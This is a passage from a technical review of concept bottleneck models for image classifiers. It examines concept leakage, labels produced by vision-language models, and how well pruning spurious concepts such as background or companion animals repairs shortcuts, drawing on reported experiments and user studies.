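| Joint CBM | 96.9% | 34.3% | 46.0% |
| Independent CBM, labels for each photograph | 85.3% | 32.8% | 26.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 81.3% | 45.7% | 12.8% |
| People | 82.5% | 94.0% | 3.2% |

Bader and colleagues stress that every model detected the new attribute less than half the time, worse than a coin flip. That is a harsh standard, because most attributes are absent from most birds and a model will usually predict "absent" when the evidence is weak. Comparing the last two columns is more informative. The independent and joint CBMs predicted the removed attribute more often than the one in the picture. The concept embedding model did much better on this comparison, although its ordinary concept accuracy was about 15 points lower.

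Another CBM, with a separate network for each concept, predicted the new attribute in 0.4% of cases and never predicted the replaced one. It seems to have predicted "absent" almost every time, yet its concept accuracy was 79.4%.

Some of the failures may come from the synthetic look of the images, since the models were trained on photographs. Testing the same models on generated images of unaltered birds would show how many of the failures do. People had little trouble with the images, though, and training on labels for individual photographs did not solve the problem.

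If a model infers attributes from the species, its mistakes come in groups. When it mistakes a crow for a blackbird, it may predict several wrong values that all fit a blackbird, and correcting one leaves the others in place. Pruning also works less well, because every value carries information about the species. If the weight on "blue crown" is deleted, the model can still recognise a blue jay by "blue back", whatever colour the back is.

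### Covering the part that a concept names

SUB changes the named attribute and checks whether the score changes accordingly. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) also reports the reverse test, which changes parts of the image that should not matter and checks whether the score stays the same.

Their simplest test blacks out one part of a bird in the image. Covering the tail should change the score for tail colour, while covering the head should not. In an ordinary CBM, covering the named part moved its concept score by 0.113 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and covering an unrelated part moved it by 0.107. The model evidently predicted tail colour from the head and body. Scores in concept embedding models moved less, by 0.035 and 0.034 respectively, but were no more selective.

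The bird dataset marks only the centre of each part, so the black patch may have left some of the part visible. The difference was clearer in everyday photographs with a box drawn around each object (0.144 against 0.095), but unrelated objects still had a large effect.

Raman and colleagues also used artificial images in which the shape at one position gave no information about the shape at another, so there was no shortcut to learn. The models predicted every concept perfectly. Even so, changing only the pixels outside a shape's region could move the score for that shape by at least 0.4, and by more than 0.9 in models with seven layers. These figures are for the changes that moved the score most, which a user might never encounter.

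When concepts are correlated, a model can predict one accurately without looking at it. Suppose $s$ values of other concepts each imply the tail colour with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and each occurs in at least a share $\beta$ of the images. If these clues occur independently, a predictor that uses nothing else has an error of at most

$$\alpha+(1-\beta)^s.$$

With $\alpha=0.02$, $\beta=0.3$ and ten clues, the error is below 5%. Training on a wider range of concept combinations weakens such clues. Raman and colleagues found that this training made the concept scores depend less on unrelated features.

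A tail score of exactly 0 or 1 can match the true value on every training image and still be computed from the bird's head. This fault differs from leakage, in which a concept's value carries extra information. If the score does come from the head, deleting the score's weight makes the model rely less on the head and leaves any reliance on the tail almost unchanged. A person can still correct the score for a bird with an unusual tail, but Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* that this doesn't change the evidence the concept predictor uses.

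Their remedy is to train on images in which someone has outlined each concept. The model computes a score for the concept at every position in the image and averages these scores to get the concept value. Training rewards high scores inside the outline and low ones outside. It also blurs the outlined region and, separately, other regions of similar size, and rewards the model if the concept value falls more when the outlined region is blurred than when the others are. On six datasets, the model's evidence for a concept lay in the right place more often than that of any of twelve other CBMs, with a lead of 8.6 to 42.2 percentage points over the best of them. The model still led when only 5% of the training images had concept labels and outlines. However, it was trained for almost exactly this measure, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would respond to edits.

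### Concept labels from other models

Many developers now use a vision-language model to produce the concept labels that their data lack. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* compares such labels with those of human annotators. On the bird images, 97% of the concepts that the object detector Grounding DINO reported were correct, and it found 90% of the concepts that were present. On artificial images of simple coloured shapes, 18% of the concepts it reported were correct, and it found 64% of those present. None of the three labelling models did well on the shapes, probably because they had learned from photographs. The paper notes that larger models might label better.

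Bottlenecks trained on these labels still often predicted the final label well. The clearest example is predicting whether a celebrity is male or female from concepts such as hair colour and glasses.

| Source of concept labels | Label score (F1) | Concept score (area under the ROC curve) |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| CLIP, in a label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Grounding DINO, in VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 |

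Areas below 0.5 are worse than guessing, which is odd, so the difference from the human-labelled model is safer to rely on than the areas themselves. The two models with the worst concepts had the best label scores. In a simpler model trained on answers from the vision-language model LLaVA, the values for "goatee" and "wearing lipstick" also each carried a good deal of information about other concepts, so pruning either value would affect more than the concept it is named after.

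Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the learned label predictor with the correct rule from concepts to the 36 classes, which showed what the predictor had obscured. They knew the rule because they used images of a single object with a known shape, colour and texture.

| Training labels for the concepts | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, learned label predictor | Class accuracy, correct rule |
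|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

With Grounding DINO's labels, the complete model classified every image correctly. A person who believed its concept values and reasoned perfectly from them would have been right 4% of the time, barely better than guessing. Concept accuracy was still 85%, probably because the detector missed many concepts and "absent" is usually the right answer.

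The learned label predictor can still work when concept values don't match their names because it has adapted to what the values actually measure. Changing a value to match its name can therefore cause a wrong prediction. This may be why correcting every concept lowered accuracy in the robot model that Skirzyński and colleagues trained on CLIP's labels.

The third row of the table shows that errors in the labels need not matter. Let $\tilde c(x)$ be the label that a model assigns to a concept, $c^*(x)$ the true one, and $h(x)$ the network's internal representation. For the standard kinds of concept predictor, training on the wrong labels gives the same result as training on the true ones if

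$$\mathbb E\big[(\tilde c(x)-c^*(x))\,h(x)\big]=0.$$

Random errors meet this condition on average because they are unrelated to the image, but the errors of a labelling model that marks a boat wherever there is water do not. Training on those labels makes the "boat" value track water.

Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest ranking labelling models by how strongly their errors correlate with the representation. Grounding DINO scored slightly better than the other two models on this measure, but its bottleneck did worst with the correct rule, so the ranking is a poor guide on its own. They were more successful at predicting how much harm comes from training concepts on a different set of images. They trained a classifier to tell those images from the task's images, and the more easily it did so, the worse the concepts transferred, with a correlation above 0.9. A developer can run this check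 without any concept labels for the task. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) takes up the idea of refining faulty labels with a small number of human annotations.

### Bottlenecks made of random words

Concept names can be meaningless or irrelevant without lowering accuracy. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) built bottleneck models whose concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. These models classified photographs from 100 everyday categories with over 85% accuracy.

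Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, had already explained why this is possible. Many bottlenecks compute $k$ concept scores as $Vh(x)$, where $h(x)$ has $d$ numbers and $V$ is a matrix, and then apply a linear label predictor. Let $w^\top h(x)$ be the score that an ordinary linear classifier would give some class. If $V$ is random, the best label predictor on top of it reproduces this score with an expected squared error of at most

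$$\lambda_{\max}\Big(1-\frac kd\Big)\lVert w\rVert^2\quad\text{for }k<d,$$

and zero for $k\ge d$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the representation in any direction. With at least $d$ random concepts, the label predictor can undo the mixing and recover the whole representation.

If there are more than $d$ concepts, a developer can therefore usually prune one and refit the label predictor to get exactly the old predictions back. Deleting a concept's weight without refitting does change the predictions, but what the concept measured may still affect the label through hundreds of other concepts.

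Tapli and colleagues made the concept predictor nonlinear so that the label predictor could no longer easily undo it. Replacing sensible concepts with meaningless ones then lowered accuracy by about 25 points. Accuracy was still near 60%, compared with 1% for guessing, so the model can get a lot of information from meaningless concepts. The researchers also propose checking a concept list before training by measuring whether each image matches a few concepts strongly or all of them about equally. This measure clearly separated sensible lists from meaningless ones on everyday photographs, but only slightly on images of birds.

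Srivastava and colleagues instead limit how many concepts each class may use. Their measure, the number of effective concepts, is the average number of nonzero weights per class:

$$\mathrm{NEC}=\frac1C\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf 1\{w_{ij}\neq0\},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. They recommend comparing models at a value of 5, which a person can read. The table gives accuracy at that setting.

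| Images and underlying network | Random concepts | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 everyday categories), CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| Birds, network trained on birds | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

With the limit of five concepts per class, random concepts do poorly in the first three rows. In the last row they reach 68.9% and beat a label-free CBM, probably because a network trained to recognise these species already separates them so well that a few random directions are enough. High accuracy under this limit is therefore weak evidence that concepts measure what their names say, unless a random layer on the same network does much worse.

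The limit has a clearer benefit for pruning, because a person can inspect every weight that affects a class. Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each bird species and counted how many predictions changed. In VLG-CBM, which had already been trained under the limit, 0.12% of predictions changed, compared with between 49% and 98% in three bottleneck models without it. A user who looked only at the top five concepts in those three models would have missed much of what drove the predictions.

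However, using fewer weights does not ensure that concept scores measure what their names say. VLG-CBM fell to 4% under the correct rule in the experiment with simple objects. Its standard training procedure also introduces a systematic error in the labels. As in the experiments of Shi and colleagues, the detector searches each image only for concepts listed for the image's true class. If "black wings" is not on a species' list, every photograph of that species is labelled as lacking black wings, even when they are clearly visible. The model can then learn to score "black wings" according to which species have the phrase on their lists, and concept accuracy measured against the same labels would count those scores as correct.

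## Pruning a known spurious concept from a post-hoc bottleneck

A global edit is easiest to test when the spurious concept is already known, as in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' experiment with tables and dogs.

### Fitting the bottleneck to a trained network

A post-hoc bottleneck keeps the trained network's representation $h(x)$ fixed and gives each concept a vector in the same space. To find the vector for "stripes", Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran 50 striped images and 50 unstriped ones through the network, then fitted a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups with a flat boundary. The concept vector $v_j$ is perpendicular to that boundary. For everyday objects they used 170 concepts from Broden, a collection of images labelled with objects, settings, textures and qualities such as blurriness.

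If the network is CLIP, words can replace the labelled images. CLIP encodes text and images in the same space, so the encoding of the word "stripes" can serve as the vector for that concept. To get a list of words, Yuksekgonul and colleagues looked up each class name in ConceptNet, a public database of facts about everyday things, and took its parts, properties, materials and categories. For "cat", these include "whiskers" and "sharp claws". This gave 206 concepts for CIFAR-10 and 527 for CIFAR-100.

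Because the model projects $h(x)$ onto each concept's vector separately, the scores overlap. If a dog in the picture shifts the representation by $v_{\text{dog}}$, the score for concept $j$ changes by

$$\Delta\hat c_j=\frac{\langle v_{\text{dog}},v_j\rangle}{\lVert v_j\rVert^2}.$$

This is zero only if the two vectors are perpendicular. A dog will probably raise the scores for "fur" and "cat" as well.

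A linear label predictor with weights $w$ and constants $b$ learns to predict the class from the scores. With $n$ training images, $k$ concepts and $K$ classes, training minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_Y\big(w^\top\hat c(x_i)+b,\,y_i\big)+\frac{\lambda}{kK}\Big(\alpha\lVert w\rVert_1+(1-\alpha)\lVert w\rVert_2^2\Big).$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. With $\alpha=0.99$, almost all of the penalty is on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many weights to exactly zero and leaves fewer for a person to read.

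The last step is optional. A residual predictor reads the whole representation and adds its own contribution to each class score:

$$s(x)=w^\top\hat c(x)+b+w_r^\top h(x)+b_r.$$

This step leaves the concept weights as they were, and a developer can switch the residual predictor off at any time.

### What the bottleneck costs in accuracy

The table compares the original networks with bottlenecks built from labelled concept images. The first three rows report accuracy, the fourth reports mean average precision (how well the model ranks images that contain an object above those that don't), and the last two report the area under the ROC curve.

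| Task | Original network | Post-hoc bottleneck | With residual predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| Birds | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Objects in everyday scenes | 77.0% | 74.1% | 76.8% |
| Skin lesions | 96.3% | 94.7% | 96.2% |
| Skin lesions, second collection | 82.1% | 73.6% | 80.1% |

The drop in performance ranges from under two points to 18. Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute the large drop on CIFAR-100 to a concept list too coarse for its classes. Using concepts from CLIP's text encoder reduced the drop, giving 83.3% on CIFAR-10 and 60.0% on CIFAR-100. They describe the bottleneck as matching the original network on both sets of skin images with only eight concepts, but it lost 8.5 points on the second set.

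On birds, a conventional CBM built on the same frozen network reached 62.9%, slightly more than the original network. But it needed labels for all 112 concepts on every training image, and to match the post-hoc bottleneck it needed about 20 times as many concept labels.

Newer designs have narrowed the gap. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) reached 87.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.7% for a linear classifier applied directly to the same CLIP representation. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), average accuracy over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a bird dataset barely rose beyond 300 concepts, and the number of concepts needed did not depend on the number of classes.

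The residual predictor does not always recover the accuracy lost by predicting from concepts. Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues generally reproduced the original accuracy results, then applied the method to recordings of everyday sounds. With concepts from a text encoder, accuracy on one collection fell from 61.3% to 55.8%, and the residual predictor raised it to 60.3%. On another, accuracy fell from 67.0% to 28.0%, and the residual predictor did not improve it.

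### Deleting a weight and rescaling the others

The simplest edit is to set the weight of the spurious concept to zero for the affected class. This also lowers the class's score whenever the concept is present, so the class may start losing to its rivals. To compensate, Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tried enlarging the remaining weights. If $P$ is the set of deleted concepts and $R$ the set of remaining ones, each remaining weight becomes

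$$\tilde w_i=w_i\left(1+\frac{\lVert w_P\rVert_1}{\lVert w_R\rVert_1}\right),\qquad i\in R.$$

The absolute weights for the class then add up to the same total as before.

In the invented example from the first section, the table score was $2\times\text{dog}+1\times\text{legs}+1\times\text{wood}$, and "bench" always scored 2.5. Deleting "dog" removes a weight of 2 and leaves weights that add up to 2, so rescaling multiplies each of them by $1+2/2=2$. The edited table score is $2\times\text{legs}+2\times\text{wood}$.

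| Photograph | Original score | "Dog" deleted | Deleted and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden table, no dog | 2 (wrong) | 2 (wrong) | 4 (right) |
| Wooden table, dog beside it | 4 (right) | 2 (wrong) | 4 (right) |
| Metal bench, dog beside it | 3 (wrong) | 1 (right) | 2 (right) |
| Wooden bench, no dog | 2 (right) | 2 (right) | 4 (wrong) |

Deletion alone fixes the metal bench but doesn't help the table without a dog, and it breaks the prediction for the table with one.

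Rescaling corrects the predictions for both tables but causes the model to misclassify the wooden bench as a table. No choice of weights could avoid an error, since a wooden table and a wooden bench without dogs have identical values for all three concepts. The model needs another concept, such as "backrest", to tell the two apart.

Pruning also leaves the other classes' weights unchanged. If the benches in the training photographs never had dogs beside them, the model may have learned a negative weight from "dog" to "bench". After the edit, a dog would still lower the score for "bench" and so make "table" more likely. Yuksekgonul and colleagues considered only positive weights, so their edits could not remove this part of a shortcut.

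### Ten planted shortcuts

The photographs came from MetaShift, a dataset that groups photographs of an object by what else is in them. Yuksekgonul and colleagues built ten scenarios, each with five classes and a shortcut for one of those classes. They compared the two edits with fine-tuning the bottleneck on photographs from the test setting. They regarded fine-tuning as a best case because developers often have no such photographs.

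| Training photographs | Test photographs | Unedited | Deleted | Deleted and rescaled | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beds with dogs | Beds with cats | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 92.0% |
| Beds with cats | Beds with dogs | 68.0% | 70.0% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| Tables with dogs | Tables with cats | 52.0% | 54.0% | 62.0% | 76.0% |
| Tables with cats | Tables with dogs | 66.0% | 70.0% | 74.0% | 76.0% |
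| Tables with books | Tables with dogs | 60.0% | 58.0% | 78.0% | 72.0% |
| Tables with books | Tables with cats | 62.0% | 68.0% | 80.0% | 82.0% |
| Cars with dogs | Cars with cats | 71.8% | 71.8% | 74.4% | 94.9% |
| Cars with cats | Cars with dogs | 62.0% | 76.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Cows with dogs | Cows with cats | 77.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Keyboards with dogs | Keyboards with cats | 62.0% | 58.0% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
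| Published average | | 65.6% | 68.6% | 75.0% | 85.9% |

On average, deletion with rescaling achieved almost half the gain from fine-tuning, without any data from the test setting. It helped in eight scenarios and made no difference in two. Deletion alone helped in five and hurt performance in three. The ten results for deletion alone average 67.7%, slightly below the published average of 68.6%.

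In every scenario, the test photographs replaced the original companion with a cat or a dog, which may explain why deletion sometimes did harm. The vectors for "dog" and "cat" probably point in similar directions, so a keyboard with a cat beside it may still get a fairly high "dog" score. Deleting the "dog" weight would then remove the cat's accidental support for the "keyboard" class.

The paper doesn't state which classes these accuracies cover in the ten scenarios, but they almost certainly cover only the class with the shortcut. The test sets had 50 photographs per class, so one photograph changes the accuracy for a single class by 2 percentage points and the average over all five classes by about 0.4. In eight of the ten scenarios, every accuracy is a multiple of 2%. The accuracies for cars with dogs and cows with dogs fit classes of 39 and 36 photographs.

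On that reading, there were 475 test cases. Deletion alone gained a net 10, including 7 in the scenario with cars and cats. Deletion with rescaling gained 46, so most of the improvement came from rescaling.

Accuracy on one class can't reveal errors like the one rescaling caused in the invented example, where a wooden bench was classified as a table. It also can't show that removing the shortcut caused the improvement. Suppose a developer doubled all three weights in that example and kept "dog". The table without a dog would score 4 and be classified correctly, as it is after deletion and rescaling. But the metal bench with a dog would score 6 as a table, so the shortcut would be stronger than before. A useful control would enlarge the weights by the same factor without deleting anything, but the experiment has none. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report accuracy over all five classes only for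 a separate study, in which 30 people chose the concepts to delete.

The concept vectors add another uncertainty because they were fitted on Broden images, not on the MetaShift photographs. Schmalwasser and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of mismatch on artificial images, where they knew the correct direction for each concept. Vectors fitted on images from the task had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the correct direction, compared with 0.47 for vectors fitted on very different images (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). A developer who deletes the weight on a poorly aligned vector may leave much of the model's reliance on the real concept in place.

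### Why the residual predictor weakens the edit

Yuksekgonul and colleagues repeated the ten scenarios with the residual predictor switched on.

| Model | Unedited | Deleted | Deleted and rescaled | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 65.6% | 68.6% | 75.0% | 85.9% |
| With residual predictor | 65.7% | 67.2% | 71.3% | 86.1% |

They attribute the smaller gain to information about the spurious concept that remains in the residual predictor. That predictor takes $h(x)$ directly as input, and deleting a concept's weight changes neither $h(x)$ nor $w_r$. Suppose every table in the training photographs had a dog beside it. The residual predictor might learn to subtract 2 from the table score whenever there is no dog. After deletion and rescaling, the table without a dog would score $4-2=2$, and the model would still classify it as a bench.

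On ordinary test images, the residual predictor recovered most of the accuracy that the bottleneck had lost, but in these scenarios it left average accuracy before editing almost unchanged. With it, accuracy for keyboards with dogs was 40% before editing, compared with 62% for the concepts alone, and rose only to 56% after deletion and rescaling. A developer who expects the setting to change might do better to switch off the residual predictor, at least while checking an edit.

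Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that even this weaker edit "would not be possible with the vanilla model", meaning the original dense network. They didn't edit that network to test the claim, although methods for editing dense classifiers already existed, and they didn't report its accuracy on the ten scenarios.

### A reproduction without the gain

In *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), Midavaine and colleagues reproduced the claims about accuracy and about doing without labelled concepts, but not the claim about editing. On MetaShift photographs, their unedited bottleneck was 86.37% accurate. Deleting the spurious concept gave 86.39%, and deleting it and rescaling gave 86.38%.

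The two experiments differ in ways that could matter. The script in the code repository for *Reproducing Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* runs six scenarios with CLIP as the underlying network, while the original experiment ran ten with a network trained on ImageNet. The original description is also inconsistent. It gives the network 50 layers in one place and 18 in another, and lists the number of training images per class as both 50 and 100.

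The reproduction started about 20 points higher, so its model may not have relied much on the shortcut. If the weight on "dog" was already close to zero, deleting it would change almost nothing. Averaging may also explain part of the result, but not all of it. If the higher figure is an average over all five classes, a nine-point gain in one class would raise it by slightly less than two points, which is still about a hundred times the largest gain that Midavaine and colleagues found.

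Yuksekgonul and colleagues link to the reproduction on their code page and recommend it, but they don't explain the difference. Until someone runs both networks on the same scenarios, the safest reading is that the gain from pruning depends heavily on the underlying network or on details of the setup.

### Removing the background from a bird classifier

Rao and colleagues tested pruning on both classes of a task at once. They also obtained their concepts differently, by looking for directions that CLIP already uses and naming them afterwards. Their tool was a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each representation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

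$$h(x)\approx\sum_j a_j(x)\,p_j,\qquad \text{loss}=\Big\lVert h(x)-\sum_j a_j(x)\,p_j\Big\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert a(x)\rVert_1.$$

The strengths $a_j(x)$ serve as concept values, and the penalty keeps most of them at zero. Rao and colleagues named concept $j$ after the word, from a list of 20,000 common English words, whose CLIP text encoding was closest in direction to $p_j$. The dictionary for the network in this test had 8,192 entries.

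The task was to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds. In the training photographs, every landbird was on a land background and every waterbird on a water background, but this was not true of the test photographs. Rao and colleagues kept the five largest weights for each class and sorted the corresponding concepts by hand into bird concepts and others. For "landbird", the bird concepts were "sparrow", "parrot" and "crow", and the others were "forest" and "clic". For "waterbird", the bird concepts were "gull" and "ducks", and the others were "landing", "beach" and "canoeing".

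| Test photographs | Unedited | Only bird concepts kept | Only bird concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 98.6% | 96.8% | 95.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.3% | 91.4% | 85.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 71.3% | 86.6% | 28.5% |
| Waterbirds on land | 57.5% | 71.3% | 28.8% |
| All | 82.8% | 89.4% | 60.8% |

Keeping only the bird concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 57.5% to 71.3% and lowered accuracy by less than two points in the groups that matched the training data. The table covers both classes, which rules out the edit merely favouring one of them. Nothing was rescaled, so the improvement came from the deletions.

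As a control, the opposite edit removed the bird concepts. The model then classified most birds by their background, and its accuracy on the mismatched photographs was under 30%. This is good evidence that the shortcut had depended in large part on the deleted background concepts.

Even after the better edit, accuracy on waterbirds was 20 points lower on land than on water, compared with 36 points before. One likely reason for the remaining gap is that the "gull" value also responds to the sea. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts inherit associations from CLIP, citing a "plane" concept that responded to an airport terminal.

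Sorting concepts by name is also less reliable than the short lists suggest. "Clic" means little, and "landing" could refer to a jetty or to a bird coming down on water. Names also depend on the vocabulary. Two of the dictionary entries responded to different kinds of bridge, and when Rao and colleagues removed the word for bridges from the vocabulary, the entries were named "prague" and "lisbon" instead. Anyone deleting place names would then have deleted these two bridge concepts.

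In *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*, Byrman, Kasteleyn and colleagues (2025) concluded that the core ideas were reproducible, but not to the extent originally presented. Many active concepts did not match their assigned names. Byrman and colleagues then extended the model with an enhanced alignment method. The extended model's concepts were more interpretable in a user study, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

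### Approximating a model trained without the concept

Rescaling enlarges all the remaining weights by the same factor, whether or not they help tell the classes apart. Retraining without the concept would fit each weight to the data, but it takes time. In *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hu, Ren and colleagues (2024) estimate the result of retraining a conventional CBM with a linear label predictor.

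They first adjust the concept predictor. Deleting a concept would change the number of outputs, which their method can't handle, so they keep the output and fix it at zero. They then update the label predictor in a single step. If $\bar g$ is the adjusted concept predictor, the new label predictor is

$$\bar f=\hat f-H^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_f L_Y\big(\hat f(\bar g(x_i)),\,y_i\big),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss.

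After training, the gradients over all training examples roughly cancelled at $\hat f$. They no longer cancel once the deleted concept is set to zero, because the old weights now produce avoidable errors. The sum of the gradients shows which weights to change, and $H$ determines how far. In the table example, this calculation would account for both benches and tables, so it would be less likely than rescaling to fix one at the expense of the other.

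The table compares F1 scores from the estimate with those from actual retraining. F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

| Task | F1, retrained | F1, estimated | Time, retrained | Time, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee X-rays, one of 10 concepts removed | 0.845 | 0.840 | 259 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| Birds, ten of 112 concepts removed | 0.781 | 0.779 | 87 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
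| Celebrity faces | 0.378 | 0.376 | 356 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

With an approximation to $H$, the estimate came within half a point of retraining in about a hundredth of the time. Using $H$ itself was slower and less accurate, giving 0.821 on the X-rays, perhaps because the inverse of such a matrix can be unstable.

Hu and colleagues removed concepts at random, so their test measures how well the method imitates retraining, not whether it repairs a shortcut. Removing a sound concept can substantially lower a model's score. On the X-rays, a model retrained on all ten concepts, with a few changes to the concept labels, scored 0.883, almost four points more than one retrained on nine.

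Retraining might not repair a planted shortcut either. If every table in the training data has a dog beside it, "leash" and "fur" predict tables almost as well as "dog" does. Retraining without "dog" can shift weight to these concepts, and an accurate estimate of retraining would show the same shift. Rescaling also increases their weights, because it enlarges all the remaining weights. A developer therefore has to find and delete these substitutes too, or collect photographs of tables without dogs.

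## Studies in which people or language models choose the concepts to remove

An experimenter who has put a dog in every training photograph knows which weight to delete, but a developer with an ordinary dataset has to decide by looking at a list of concept names and weights.

### Thirty volunteers and nine planted shortcuts

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested whether people can make that judgement. They trained post-hoc bottlenecks on nine tasks with five classes each and planted a shortcut in one class per task. In one task, every training photograph of a keyboard also showed a cat, but the test photographs did not. The 30 volunteers, who were machine-learning researchers and practitioners, did not know about the cats. For each task, they saw the class names and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class, and selected which concepts to delete. The instructions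 suggested removing concepts that seemed unrelated to the class. The volunteers learned how their edits had changed accuracy only after finishing all nine tasks.

Participants deleted an average of 3.65 concepts per task and took 34 seconds. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared the participants' choices with deleting the same number of the ten concepts at random, and with a greedy search that used test photographs to find the most helpful deletions. They also fine-tuned the model on photographs from the test setting. The table shows accuracy on the affected class.

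| Model | Unedited | Random deletion | Volunteers | Greedy search | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 62.0% | 60.4% | 71.9% | 74.0% | 82.4% |
| With residual predictor | 64.2% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 76.6% | 85.6% |

All 30 volunteers improved the bottleneck on average across the tasks. Eight improved it in every task, and 26 improved it in at least six. The average gain ranged from under 3 points for paintings with lamps to almost 27 points for keyboards with cats.

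The edits did little damage to the other four classes. Average accuracy over all five classes rose from 80.3% to 82.2%, and the ten-point gain in the affected class accounts for that whole rise. Fine-tuning improved the affected class more than the edits did, but the other four classes lost an average of five to six points, which left accuracy over all five at 79.9%.

The researchers don't say whether they rescaled the remaining weights after each deletion, as they did in one version of their controlled experiment. They probably did, because CLIP usually gives an image a positive score for any piece of text, so deleting positive weights without rescaling would lower the class's score on nearly every photograph and could hardly raise its accuracy. If they did, random deletion also enlarged the remaining weights, which makes it the control that the controlled experiment lacked. Random deletion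 slightly lowered accuracy, so the volunteers' gain must then have come from their choices.

The volunteers may have needed only to spot an odd concept, rather than the shortcut itself. The concepts came from database entries for the five classes (beach, bus, airplane, keyboard and bird in the keyboard task), so the list may have had no "cat" concept. A model that used cats to recognise keyboards would then have had to put weight on something similar, such as an animal concept from the "bird" entry, which would look out of place among concepts for keyboards. Real shortcuts can be harder to spot, because a concept such as "water" looks reasonable on a list for ships.

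The residual predictor hardly weakened these edits, but in the controlled experiment it had cut the gain by more than a third. Yuksekgonul and colleagues don't explain the difference. The controlled experiment took its concepts from labelled images, while the user study took them from CLIP's text encoder, which had given more accurate bottlenecks on other tasks. Better concepts may have left the residual predictor less to learn, including about the shortcut.

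### Six students whose deletions did harm

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, got the opposite result in a smaller study. Six computer science graduate students each edited a post-hoc bottleneck for two tasks. One was telling landbirds from waterbirds, where the background is the shortcut. The other used MetaShift photographs of cats and dogs, where the shortcut is an indoor or outdoor setting. The students saw all the concepts a model used, roughly 10 to 30, and marked the spurious ones. The researchers said in the instructions that they had added some potentially spurious concepts to the list.

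Deleting the marked concepts lowered average worst-group accuracy from 25.8% to 13.9% on birds and from 84.5% to 73.9% on cats and dogs. The results varied widely between sessions, with standard deviations of about 15 points on both tasks, so six sessions are weak evidence of the size of the drop.

Enouen and Galhotra then retrained the label predictor without the deleted concepts. This raised worst-group accuracy to 33.2% on birds and brought it back to 84.4% on cats and dogs, but the retrained models took the same shortcuts through other concepts. The original bird model had relied on "harbor" and "lake" for waterbirds and on "forest" and "tree" for landbirds. The retrained model used "water" and "bamboo" instead. On cats and dogs, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase". These substitutes are of the same kind as "leash" and "fur" in the example of tables and dogs.

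### Using the deletions to reweight the training data

Their remedy, CBDebug (short for Concept Bottleneck Debugger), changes the training data so that the shortcut stops being useful. It has three steps.

The method first labels each training image $i$ with the model's scores $v_i$ for the concepts that the user marked. If the user marked "lake" and "forest", these scores roughly describe the image's background, although nobody has labelled backgrounds by hand.

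The second step gives each image a weight. The method makes a copy of the data in which it shuffles the class labels $y$, which breaks any link between class and background. It then trains a classifier to tell shuffled pairs of $v$ and $y$ from real ones. If $\eta(y_i,v_i)$ is the estimated probability that a pair comes from the shuffled copy, the image's weight is

$$u_i=\frac{\eta(y_i,v_i)}{1-\eta(y_i,v_i)}.$$

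A waterbird on land is rare in the real data and common in the shuffled copy, so it gets a large weight. With a perfect classifier, the weight would equal $p(v)\,p(y)/p(v,y)$, which would make the marked concepts and the class independent. The table compares the average weights for one student's choices with the weights, calculated from the group sizes, that would make background and class independent.

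| Training photographs | Number | CBDebug's average weight | Weight needed for independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 7.1 | 14.7 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

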